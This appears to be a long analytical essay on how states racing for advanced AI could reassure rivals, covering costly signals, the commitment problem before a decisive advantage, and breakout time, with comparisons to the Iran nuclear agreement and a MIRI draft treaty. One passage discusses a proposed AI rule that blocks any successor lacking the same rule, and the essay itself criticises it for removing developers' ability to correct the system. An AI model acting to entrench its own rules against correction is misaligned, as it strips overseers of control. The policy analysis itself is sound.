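*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) accepts that a state can reveal its motives by choosing defensive forces, but argues that this seldom works. If defence is much stronger than attack, a greedy state will buy defensive forces too, so they reveal nothing. If attack is much stronger, a security-seeking state can't rely on defensive forces alone. On this account, a state can reveal its motives safely only when offensive and defensive forces can be told apart and neither has a large advantage. Otherwise, it has to make itself more vulnerable to reassure anyone.

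AI mostly belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive postures can't be distinguished, because the same data centres and models serve both purposes. A model that searches software for security flaws does the same work whether its owner wants to repair the flaws or attack through them. The difference appears in what the owner does with the flaws. An owner that reports a flaw to the software's maker gives up the chance to exploit it, so an aggressor loses more than a defender by regularly reporting serious flaws. Rivals would still learn little about the flaws a state kept to itself.

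Protecting model weights from theft could, like Egypt's missiles, cover an advance, even though it looks defensive. Strong security would help a state build a lead in secret and make its programme harder to sabotage. When attack and defence are this hard to separate, Montgomery's point suggests that a state's efforts to reassure its AI rivals will usually involve making itself more vulnerable.

### What five AI moves would cost

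Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that reassuring a rival is harder than convincing it that one is willing to fight, partly because the best-known reassuring signals endanger even honest states. But Yoder points out that a credible signal has to be a burden only to a dishonest sender. The table applies that test to five steps a government might take or require of its companies. The dishonest sender, or pretender, is a greedy state posing as a security-seeking one.

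| Move | Cost to a sincere state | Cost to a pretender |
|---|---|---|
| **Publishing safety research** | Small | Small |
| **Releasing model weights** | Large if the model is its best | Large if the model is its best, small if it has a better one |
| **Opening a laboratory to foreign evaluators** | Exposed secrets | Exposed secrets and possible discovery |
| **Capping training runs** | Lost benefits, and danger if the rival races | The same, plus the lead it wanted |
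| **Forgoing AI in nuclear command** | Usually small | Usually small |

Publishing safety research reveals almost nothing about whether a state is greedy or security-seeking. If nine in ten security-seeking states would publish it and eight in ten greedy ones would too, seeing it published should raise a rival's confidence that the state is security-seeking only from 50% to 53%. A greedy state might gain from publishing, since it too would suffer if a rival lost control of its AI. The research could still sway a rival that races only because it thinks the technology is safe. A state would give up more by publishing the flaws in its own models, and doing so would be somewhat more convincing.

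If a state released the weights of its best model, it would lose its lead. A state that planned to dominate would need that lead, so the release would be strong evidence that it had no such plan. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the released model is the best one. A state that did plan to dominate could publish last year's model, win customers and keep the better one to itself.

Yoder's article also shows why the motive behind a cooperative act is hard to read. States with incompatible goals have an incentive to present their cooperative acts as evidence about the issues their rival cares about most. A company may release weights to undercut a competitor's prices, and its government may describe the release as proof of goodwill. Even a sincere release could be a mistake, because it would strengthen a greedy rival as much as a frightened one.

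Opening a laboratory to foreign evaluators comes closer to what Yoder's test requires. Both types of state risk losing trade secrets, but only the pretender also risks evaluators finding a programme it has denied having. The signal works only if access covers the places where such a programme could be. A government that opened one laboratory and kept another closed would face roughly the same risk whatever its intentions. Wider access makes the signal stronger but also lets a hostile visitor learn more.

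A cap on training runs is potentially the strongest signal of the five. Security-seeking and greedy states both lose the benefits of stronger models and risk being overtaken, but a greedy state also gives up what it was racing for. If six in ten security-seeking states would accept a cap and only two in ten greedy ones would, a rival that was 50% confident a state was security-seeking should become 75% confident after seeing it accept.

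These shares depend heavily on the cap being a real sacrifice. A state that lacks the chips to exceed it gives up nothing, and better algorithms may let a state build stronger models within it. The signal is also weaker if the state is rising. Yoder points out that a rising state may cooperate because others can still punish it, and stop once it is strong enough not to fear punishment. A country that is behind would gladly accept a cap that also stopped the leader, whatever it planned to do after catching up, so the same cap is better evidence when the leader adopts it.

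Most states give up little by keeping AI out of nuclear command, because a greedy government has as much reason as a peaceful one to fear a nuclear launch caused by a software error. The most reluctant state might be a frightened one that expects a first strike to destroy its leaders and communications and wants automated systems to guarantee retaliation. Refusal would then be poor evidence of greed, and acceptance might mean only that the state trusted its submarines to survive. Outsiders would also struggle to check what software a command system used. Keeping AI out is still worthwhile because it makes an accidental war less likely whether the rival is greedy or peaceful, but a government should not treat it as evidence that its rival would hold back elsewhere.

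## Promises made before a decisive advantage

A rival can learn something about a government's present aims from a cap on its training runs. But the rival may worry more about how that government would behave if its AI programme succeeded and nobody could punish it any longer. The worst case is a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest stress that its holder would get its way in every field, indefinitely, so a two-year lead in cyberweapons would not qualify.

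Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, writes that if the United States alone had artificial superintelligence (ASI) and used it fully, either the Communist Party would fall from power or China would cease to be a great power. He distinguishes a state's certainty of winning from its ability to win with little loss to itself. A state certain it could subdue its rival could still decide against it, because a few of its own cities might burn or because it would lose the gains from trade.

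### Four steps to a decisive advantage

The argument that AI could produce such an advantage has four steps:

1. A lead in AI compounds, so that a small head start becomes a large one.
2. The leader can convert its lead into military power.
3. That power defeats nuclear retaliation.
4. Rivals cannot catch up in time.

All four steps must hold. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6%. But they are not independent, because a sudden enough leap in AI would make all of them more likely.

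AI progress could compound once AI systems do most AI research, because each generation would help to build the next. Delaney thinks this could go very far, since chip production and algorithms both have room to improve by many orders of magnitude. The speed of this loop would depend on how much AI speeds up research. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that a decisive advantage is possible, but they think only a very rapid leap could bring one. If the gains came gradually, they would spread across borders, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, and states with their own programmes would stay roughly level.

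A leader in AI might convert its lead into military power through new weapons, crippling cyberattacks, or economic growth so fast that no rival could match its spending. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that this would be quick. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to pass through factories, budgets and training exercises. At each stage, people with conflicting interests make thousands of small decisions, and AI can't remove those conflicts.

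Fearon allows one important exception, an AI that finds every intrusion in its owner's networks while disabling the enemy's communications. Such an AI could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a while. He also thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A lead in AI could therefore be dangerous long before it gave the leader a decisive advantage.

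### Nuclear weapons and the time to respond

Katzke and Futerman agree with Fearon that a decisive advantage would have to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. The leader would need to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, a cyberattack might disable the command system, and AI might design much better missile defences.

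Fearon replies that such a plan would consist of thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. A calculation supports him. If a country has 300 nuclear weapons and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is about 5%. Even at 99.9% for each weapon, there is about a one in four chance that at least one survives.

The calculation does not cover an attack on the command system, because such an attack could disable many weapons at once. Fearon answers that governments can disconnect command systems from outside networks and use printed codes. He also thinks the damage would be temporary unless missiles or troops followed. A state facing perfect missile defence could still smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country or send them by sea. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, is partly a response to American missile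 defence.

Delaney similarly expects that more exotic schemes, such as tiny drones that jam the launch mechanisms, would leave dozens of warheads usable. Fearon's argument is weaker if the leap is sudden, because several of his countermeasures take time to put in place. It also offers no reassurance to countries without nuclear weapons.

The last step concerns how much time rivals have. Delaney notes that China might remain behind even with copies of American models, because it has less compute to run them on, and that a leader could also interfere with its rivals' programmes. But model weights can leak, as Manhattan Project secrets leaked to the Soviet Union. In the same RAND volume, Karl Mueller expects armies and economies to need more than a few years to absorb AGI after somebody builds it. A rival can also remain safe without catching up in AI, as long as it keeps some nuclear weapons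 usable, which is much easier.

The nuclear step therefore looks like the weakest of the four. Yet Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China will *expect* near-total disempowerment if the United States alone gets superintelligence. Mueller also distinguishes between what the technology can do and what leaders believe about it. A government that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail might act just as it would if it were right.

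### The commitment problem

Patell and Guest describe the danger with a small game. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage over State B. B can attack now, which lowers each side's payoff by c, or wait. If B waits, A gets the advantage and either leaves B alone or subdues it. If A subdues B, B loses L, while A gains D if it is greedy and nothing if it is security-seeking. The examples here use c = 20, D = 50 and L = 100.

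| | Greedy A | Security-seeking A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B attacks now** | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| **B waits and A leaves it alone** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B waits and A subdues it** | 50 | 0 | −100 |

Suppose B knows that A is greedy. A would like to promise to leave B alone, and B would like to accept, because both would get 0 if A kept the promise and −20 if B attacked. But once A has its advantage, it will prefer the 50 it could get by breaking the promise. B can foresee this, so it attacks, and both get −20.

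This is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself now to a promise it will have reason to break once it is stronger. Fearon described it in 1995 as one of the main reasons rational states fight, and Robert Powell developed it in 2006. Better intelligence can help two frightened states that misread each other, but it would not help in the example because nobody there is deceived or mistaken.

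If B is unsure of A's type, it compares the cost of attacking with the expected loss from waiting. B attacks if the probability that A would subdue it is greater than c/L, which is 20% here. So B waits only if it is at least 80% confident that A will leave it alone.

An attack of this kind is preventive. Mueller distinguishes it from a pre-emptive attack, which a state launches because it believes the enemy is about to strike. Pre-emption may be lawful, but prevention usually is not. Preventive attacks on an AI programme could include missile strikes on data centres, the killing of researchers, cyberattacks and sabotage.

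Katzke and Futerman argue that a state cannot race for a decisive advantage without a serious risk that its rivals will attack. The rivals might not attack if they did not understand what was at stake, but then they would not be racing, and the state would have little reason to race. The state could try to work in secret, but an enormous project would be hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold back if they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game on advanced AI in which the states that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

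Players in a war game don't suffer the real losses of an attack, and Mueller gives several reasons why Beijing might not launch one. It might let the Americans succeed first, then steal the results and put them to better use. It might doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. And leaders generally avoid wars that they know to be very risky. But Mueller worries about the exception of Japan, which went to war against a much stronger country in 1941 because it found the alternative intolerable.

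### Friendly acts by a rising state

State A might try to avoid an attack by behaving well before it gains its advantage. A rival would give good behavior little weight because, as Yoder points out, a rising state has reason to cooperate while others can still stop its rise. In AI, the "rising" state may already be the strongest, since "rising" here means that it expects to become much stronger than it is now.

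Yoder's main example is China in the early 2000s. China had done little to challenge the American-led order, but some observers pointed out that it would have behaved the same way if it planned to challenge that order later. The United States hedged but did not go to war. Uncooperative behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. A rising state may contribute little to shared institutions because it opposes them, or because a stronger state is already paying for them. Nineteenth-century Britain had this difficulty in judging the protectionist United States, which later turned out to share many of Britain's aims.

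A rising state's growing power makes its threats more credible, while making its assurances less so. If the state shows that it is willing to fight today, others can assume it will be at least as willing when it is stronger.

How the United States behaves under present constraints is weak evidence of how it would behave without them, and a penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. They also describe a type-shift problem, in which a country's intentions change. Leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis noted, and may change their own minds as dominance comes within reach. Even a 3% chance of such a change each year adds up to about 22% over eight years, which is enough in the example to make B attack.

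Yoder suggests two partial remedies. The threatened state can oppose the rising one to a limited degree regardless of how the rising state behaves, so that a greedy state gains less by pretending. Or it can withdraw from a region. The rising state then no longer has to behave well there and is more likely to reveal what it wants. Both remedies make good behaviour more informative, but limited opposition also burdens a sincere state, and withdrawal gives a greedy state something it wanted.

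### Why a greedy state gains more from being believed

Patell and Guest show why a sincere state cannot prove itself by making a sacrifice if a decisive advantage is coming. A greedy state gains more from being believed, so it has more reason to make the same sacrifice. In the example, being believed by B raises a security-seeking A's payoff from −20 to 0, a gain of 20, and a greedy A's from −20 to 50, a gain of 70. In general, the gains are c and D + c.

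Suppose A burns money or gives up a valuable project to show its good intentions. This is a sunk cost, which A pays at once whatever it does later. A will pay up to 20 to avoid the attack if it seeks security, and up to 70 if it is greedy. A greedy A would therefore match any payment that a security-seeking A would make. A price above 70 would deter the greedy A, but the security-seeking A would risk war rather than pay more than 20.

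A sunk cost does not make a greedy state pass up an immediate chance to exploit its rival, as the first step in Kydd's model does, and the eventual prize is much larger.

Spreading the payments out does not help. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a base abroad, fall due in the future whatever the state does. A greedy state would count them as part of the price of dominance. They would restrain it even less if it could stop paying once nobody was able to object.

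It matters whether the cost depends on the state keeping its promise. Patell and Guest describe two kinds that do. A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a penalty if it breaks its word, for example by making a public pledge. A state incurs a reducible cost at the start and recovers it if it keeps its promise, like a deposit. The next table shows A's payoffs for a cost of 60, assuming that B believes the promise and does not attack.

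| Kind of cost | Greedy A keeps its promise | Greedy A breaks it | Security-seeking A keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk** | −60 | −10 | −60 |
| **Instalment** | −60 | −10 | −60 |
| **Tied hands** | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| **Reducible** | 0 | −10 | 0 |

In the first two rows, greedy A gets 50 more by breaking its promise than by keeping it, and raising the cost would not change that difference. In the last two, it does better to keep the promise because the penalty is larger than D. Both types then behave alike, so B never learns which type it is facing but no longer needs to know.

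A penalty for breaking the promise also limits the type-shift problem. Patell and Guest calculate that B will attack if the chance of a change of type is greater than c/L, but they assume that a state that turned greedy would break its promise. If the penalty exceeds D, a newly greedy state keeps its promise too. A change of type is still dangerous if the promise rests on goodwill, or if the new leaders value dominance much more than expected.

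### Finding a large enough penalty

It is hard to find a penalty for breaking a promise that will still hurt a state with a decisive advantage. The usual candidate is damage to reputation. A leader who breaks a public pledge may lose support at home, and other countries may stop trusting the state.

American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Yoder reports experiments in which the domestic backlash against breaking an assurance was smaller than the backlash against failing to carry out a threat, or did not appear at all. Allies could punish a broken promise, but only if they disapproved, mattered to the state and could do without it. Patell and Guest cite a more favourable survey experiment on East Asia, whose author concluded that the risk to a state's reputation can make its assurances credible. But a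 state that could dominate everyone would have much less need of a good reputation. Patell and Guest think breaking a promise would still do such a state some harm, since ruling by fear is worse than prospering among willing partners, but probably not enough on its own to make it keep its word.

Nuclear retaliation is a far heavier penalty than treaty sanctions, and it does not depend on a treaty. If Fearon is right that Chinese weapons would survive, an American government that tried to subdue China would risk its own cities. Promises are therefore hardest to believe when a decisive advantage would let one side disable the other's nuclear weapons. If China's weapons would survive, Beijing would not have to rely on American promises, but it would have to be confident of that survival. Mueller notes that a state's vulnerability reassures others only if they believe they could hurt it badly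 enough.

Patell and Guest also consider escrow, in which a state deposits something valuable with a third party, which returns it only if the state keeps its promise. It is hard to decide when to return the deposit, because if the United States got it back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack. Their best candidate for the deposit is AI chips. The United States could place a large stock of them in a country it does not control and keep using them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

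The deposit would have to be worth more to the depositor than dominance, and a state made rich by AI might not mind losing it. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or choosing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical treasures. A dominant state might also retake the deposit by force, although it would have to strike the host and its rival at the same time. And if the rival attacked despite the deposit, the depositor could lose the deposit on top of its losses from the war. With a deposit of 60 in the example, A would lose 80 instead of 20.

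Another idea is automatic degradation, in which a first strike would shut down some of the attacker's assets, such as the power supply to its military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to stop them. The mechanism would need very reliable evidence of a first strike, because an enemy could try to trigger it by faking one. An owner that kept a way to cancel the shutdown would use it once dominant.

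### Removing the option

A foreclosure guarantee makes a state unable to subdue its rivals, rather than punishing it for doing so. For example, the United States could build AI systems that lack the skills to design decisive weapons, or that refuse to use those skills against other countries. Delaney imagines a rule that American AI must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule.

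Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably refuse to design weapons. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also easily remove its safeguards, and the state making the promise would hold the weights. To trust the promise, rivals would have to believe both that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. Even a model that refused to design weapons might, in ordinary research, invent a material or manufacturing process that people could use to make them. Banning all such research would give up much of what makes AI valuable.

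The self-perpetuating rule is dangerous because it would deliberately take away developers' ability to correct a system's goals if those goals turn out to be wrong. The same technique could also lock in a dictator's principles.

A state could build a promise not to strike first into its weapons. In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that technology might one day produce "active shields", weapons usable only in defence. A lock might let a shield fire only after it detected an attack. Rivals would need to know that the lock was real and that it covered most of the owner's arsenal. It would also have to resist trickery, since the owner might fake an attack to unlock the shield and an enemy might hide one to keep it locked. Patell and Guest think a geographical limit is more practical, because a missile can determine its location more easily than who started a war. Nuclear weapons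 already have locks that stop officers from using them without authorisation, but these don't restrain the state.

Patell and Guest regard these devices as speculative. Among nearer-term steps, they propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI should behave. They also propose appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. Such legislation would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might be over in an hour and involve no soldiers. New rules on AI weapons could also alarm rivals, who might infer that such weapons were nearly ready.

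These steps would make a promise slower to break and a breach easier to see, which has some value while Congress and the courts can still restrain a president. Katzke and Futerman warn that Congress and the courts might not be able to, because whoever controlled an AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies could also overpower institutions at home. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it afterwards.

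### Does uncertainty make reassurance easier?

Patell and Guest agree that reassurance would be very difficult if a rival were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. But they think real rivals will be much less sure. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it to subdue others. Modest steps might then be enough to prevent an attack.

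Their own game partly supports them. Let q be the probability, in Beijing's view, that the United States will gain the advantage, and g the probability that it would then subdue China. Beijing waits if q × g is at most c/L. The table gives the highest g at which Beijing still waits.

| Beijing's estimate that the US will gain the advantage | Subjugation 5 times as bad as attacking | Subjugation 50 times as bad |
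|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 20% | 2% |
| **25%** | 80% | 8% |
| **10%** | 100% | 20% |

In the middle column, Beijing can wait if it puts the chance of an American advantage at 25%, even when it thinks Washington is probably greedy. The last column is much less comforting, and it applies both to a government that regards subjugation as a catastrophe and to one that can attack with little harm to itself. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival might expect to keep a limited strike or cyberattack from growing into a full war. Such an attack may only delay the other side's programme, so it is worth less than the table implies, but a government could repeat it.

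The comparison also depends on what someone already believes. Uncertainty reassures someone who would otherwise be sure that a decisive advantage was coming, but for someone persuaded by Fearon that such an advantage is nearly impossible, it raises q and makes an attack more tempting. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do. That is difficult because AI companies attract investment by exaggerating, and because Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

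Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other's progress, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies that speed leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. Both positions are hard to reconcile with relying on uncertainty to keep the peace.

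Doubt is also likely to fade. If American AI improved quickly and visibly, Beijing's estimate might rise from 25% towards 100%, and the chance of greed it could tolerate would fall from 80% to 20% in the middle column. A reassurance that was adequate one year could be far too weak the next. A rival that expected this, and expected an attack to become harder with time, might attack while it still could.

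Uncertainty also does not make the promise more believable. If the United States has only a 25% chance of gaining the advantage, being believed is worth 32.5 to a greedy American government (a quarter of 50, plus the 20 it saves by avoiding war) but still only 20 to a sincere one. The penalty for breaking the promise must be as large as before, because Washington would decide whether to keep its word after it had the advantage, when dominance would again be worth 50.

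Patell and Guest offer one more reason for hope, which is that if Beijing expected to catch up within a few years, an American promise would have to hold only until then. But an advantage that will soon fade also gives a greedy government a reason to use it quickly. If that government put the danger of being overtaken at 30, a penalty of 50 would no longer restrain it, and the penalty would have to be at least 80.

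## Breakout time: how quickly a cheater could get ahead

A state has less need to trust a rival's promise if it could detect a violation and respond before the rival benefited. Its ability to do so depends on the rival's breakout time, which is how long a party to an agreement would need to get from what the agreement permits to the capability it forbids. Negotiators built the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, around this measure, and proposals for limiting AI now use it too.

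### The one-year target

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235. Centrifuges typically enrich uranium to less than 5% for power reactors, and bombs use about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, counts about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one bomb. Iran's breakout time was the time it would need to produce that much.

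Olli Heinonen, formerly the IAEA's deputy director-general for safeguards, estimated how long Iran would have needed to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a 2015 Washington Institute fact sheet. Starting from natural uranium, this takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work. Iran had about 9,000 first-generation centrifuges running, and each did at most one unit a year, so it would have needed six to seven months. It also had several tons of uranium already enriched to 3.5%, and starting from that would have cut the time to three months.

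The agreement therefore limited both the centrifuges and the stock of enriched uranium. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a summary of the April 2015 framework, gives the main figures, which the final agreement kept.

| | Before | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Installed centrifuges** | About 19,000 | 6,104, with 5,060 enriching |
| **Low-enriched uranium** | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg |
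| **US estimate of breakout time** | 2–3 months | At least 12 months |

Iran also agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67% for 15 years, and to let inspectors monitor its uranium mills and centrifuge workshops as well as its enrichment plants.

Experts disagreed about the official estimate that Iran would need at least a year to break out, even though the physics is well known. Heinonen calculated that 6,500 centrifuges, the number in press reports at the time, would need about nine months, or seven to eight if Iran kept 500 kg of low-enriched uranium. The same arithmetic gives about twelve months for 5,060 centrifuges starting with no stock. The official estimate probably assumed that the centrifuges would run below their best rate.

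According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the measure also covered only the production of material in declared plants, although US intelligence thought Iran more likely to use secret ones. It left out the work of building the rest of the bomb, which would also have taken about a year but could have been done at the same time. However, the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* notes that no government is likely to risk everything on a single untested bomb, and making material for several would take longer.

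The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that breakout time would fall from a year to four months by the agreement's thirteenth year, as Iran brought in better centrifuges that the agreement allowed.

### After the United States left

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019, and in February 2021 it stopped the extra monitoring that the agreement required. The estimates below come from the White House, the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021), and the Congressional Research Service.

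| When | Estimated time to make one bomb's worth of uranium |
|---|---|
| **Before the agreement** | 2–3 months |
| **While the limits held** | At least 12 months |
| **December 2020** | 3–4 months |
| **March 2022** | As little as one week |
| **May 2025** | Probably less than one week |

Returning to the limits would not have restored the full year. State Department officials said Iran had learned too much from running more advanced centrifuges, and dismantling the machines would not erase that knowledge.

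Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked again from February 2026. According to a Reuters report carried in Aaj TV's *US intelligence*, American agencies estimated after the first strikes that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, up from an earlier estimate of three to six months. These figures measure the time to build a complete bomb, so they do not belong in the table above.

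Inspectors have lost track of the material. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further work to reach weapons grade. The IAEA thinks this would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further, the Miami Herald reported. In a report of 13 November 2026, the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to the Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, adds that inspectors have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the June 2025 bombing began.

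Western governments pressed Tehran at the IAEA's board on 19 November to let inspectors return to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief replied that the agency cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Iran reaffirmed in a June 2026 memorandum with Washington that it will not develop nuclear weapons, but this promise is weak evidence of its intentions as long as nobody can check it.

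The agreement collapsed even though inspectors reported Iran's breaches from the start. The United States had already left the agreement and used its main penalty, so it had little left to threaten. For three years, Iran was about a week from having enough material for a bomb, yet a public US intelligence assessment in 2025 still found that it was not building a weapon. Breakout time measures only what a state could do, but when it falls to a week, the other side must choose between trusting that state's intentions and attacking.

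### Detect, decide and respond

The reasoning behind the one-year target implies that, in general, restraint is safe only if the rival's breakout time is longer than the time needed to detect a breach, decide on a response and carry it out.

The Washington Institute fact sheet shows how quickly the stages use up a year.

| | Open breach | Concealed breach |
|---|---|---|
| **First detection** | Two weeks at worst | At least two months, for laboratory analysis of samples |
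| **Confirmation** | One or two more weeks for the IAEA's board to act | At least another month, for new samples and Iran's explanations |
| **Time left to respond** | Reasonable | Three or four months |

Heinonen also warned of a "creep-out", in which a state exceeds a limit a little at a time so that no single step seems worth a crisis. Under the interim deal of 2013, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium had stayed above the agreed 7.5 tons, and the talks went on. The hardest case was a "sneak-out" through plants that inspectors did not know about.

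The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* accepted the rule but argued that a year was too short. The Israeli analyst Emily Landau, in an article quoted in Mosaic's *Iran Negotiations Will Fail Even If They Succeed* (2014), expected political constraints and disputes over evidence to slow every stage. Governments that have spent years negotiating an agreement are reluctant to declare it broken.

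When the rule holds, a state needs much less trust. Early warning raises S, the payoff to a state whose rival cheats, because the rival gains little before others stop it. With R = 3, T = 2 and P = 1, raising S from −9 to 0.5 lowers the trust threshold from 10/11 to 1/3. Only Iran's breakout time mattered in the Iran agreement, but in an agreement on AI, Washington and Beijing would each have to be satisfied with the other's.

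### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to end in human extinction. Under their November 2025 draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would limit the number of operations (FLOP) a training run can use.

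| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| **Training run above 10²⁴ operations** | Banned |
| **Further training of an existing model above 10²³** | Banned |
| **Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴** | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed methods |
| **Training run below 10²²** | Free |
| **Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents** | Allowed only in declared and monitored facilities |

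The ban applies to training runs smaller than some that developers had already completed. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computation instead.

The chip limit makes the training limits effective. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, if they used fast 8-bit arithmetic and ran at half their capacity. A banned run on unmonitored chips would therefore be impractically slow. The protection is weaker against further training of an existing model, which is probably where a cheater would start. The same chips would pass the limit on further training in about 73 days.

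A government could hide far more than 16 chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They also discuss the objection that, with so many chips already in the world, breakout would be too quick to stop. If states scrapped existing chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft instead keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and relies on monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules. It also lets the coalition cap chip production so that no member can stockpile chips and then leave.

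### An example with 10,000 hidden chips

Suppose a government hides 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest number that intelligence services could probably find. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but the cluster runs at 40% of its theoretical speed. Training a dangerous model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly what outside analysts estimated for the largest runs of 2025.

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

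5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

If better software let the government train an equally capable model with a third of the operations, it would need about 16 months.

The result depends on these assumptions:

- Dangerous capability requires 5 × 10²⁶ operations with current methods. Nobody knows the true figure.
- The cheater trains one model from scratch and does not build on an existing one.
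- It has its data, code and power ready on the first day, and no run fails.
- It neither adds nor loses chips, and they have connections fast enough to work as one machine.
- Each chip runs at the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 990 trillion operations a second, rounded up.
- Software efficiency stays the same throughout the run.

Some of these assumptions overstate the cheater's speed, and others understate it. The next table shows the effect of changing one or two at a time.

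| Change to the example | Time needed |
|---|---|
| **None** | 4 years |
| **8-bit arithmetic, which doubles each chip's speed** | 2 years |
| **Software three times as efficient** | 16 months |
| **Both of these** | 8 months |
| **A dangerous model needs only 10²⁶ operations** | 10 months |
| **100,000 hidden chips** | 5 months |

Suppose the other side needs a year to find the hidden cluster and six months to decide and respond. A breakout time of four years would leave a comfortable margin, but 16 months would be two months too short. The response could be sanctions, sabotage or resuming training on its own declared chips, which might outnumber the hidden ones many times.

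A cheater that waited for better software could finish in less than four years. If efficiency triples every year, the government could leave its chips switched off for 16 months and then complete the run in 11 months with the better software. It would have its model after 27 months, and for more than half of that time the chips would use no power and give off no heat for anyone to notice.

### Why AI differs from uranium

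AI models can speed up the research that produces their successors, whereas a stock of enriched uranium reduces the work left to do but does not make centrifuges spin faster. The table shows a hypothetical path to a dangerous system, divided into four stages that would each take a year of work at today's speed. In the last column, each completed stage doubles the speed of the work that follows.

| Where the agreement stops everyone | Time left at constant speed | Time left if speed doubles at each stage |
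|---|---|---|
| **After stage 1** | 36 months | 10.5 months |
| **After stage 2** | 24 months | 4.5 months |
| **After stage 3** | 12 months | 1.5 months |

A limit halfway along the path gives two years' warning in the first case and less than five months in the second. The doubling is an invented figure and probably exaggerates the effect on a cheater with few chips. Even if AI researchers design better software, training runs and experiments still need chips.

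The threshold for a dangerous model is also much harder to locate than the 27 kg threshold for uranium. If a permitted model turned out to be dangerous already, its owner would only have to run it, so the breakout time would be close to zero. Scher and colleagues say that controls would then have to cover the use of models as well as their training, which would be more invasive.

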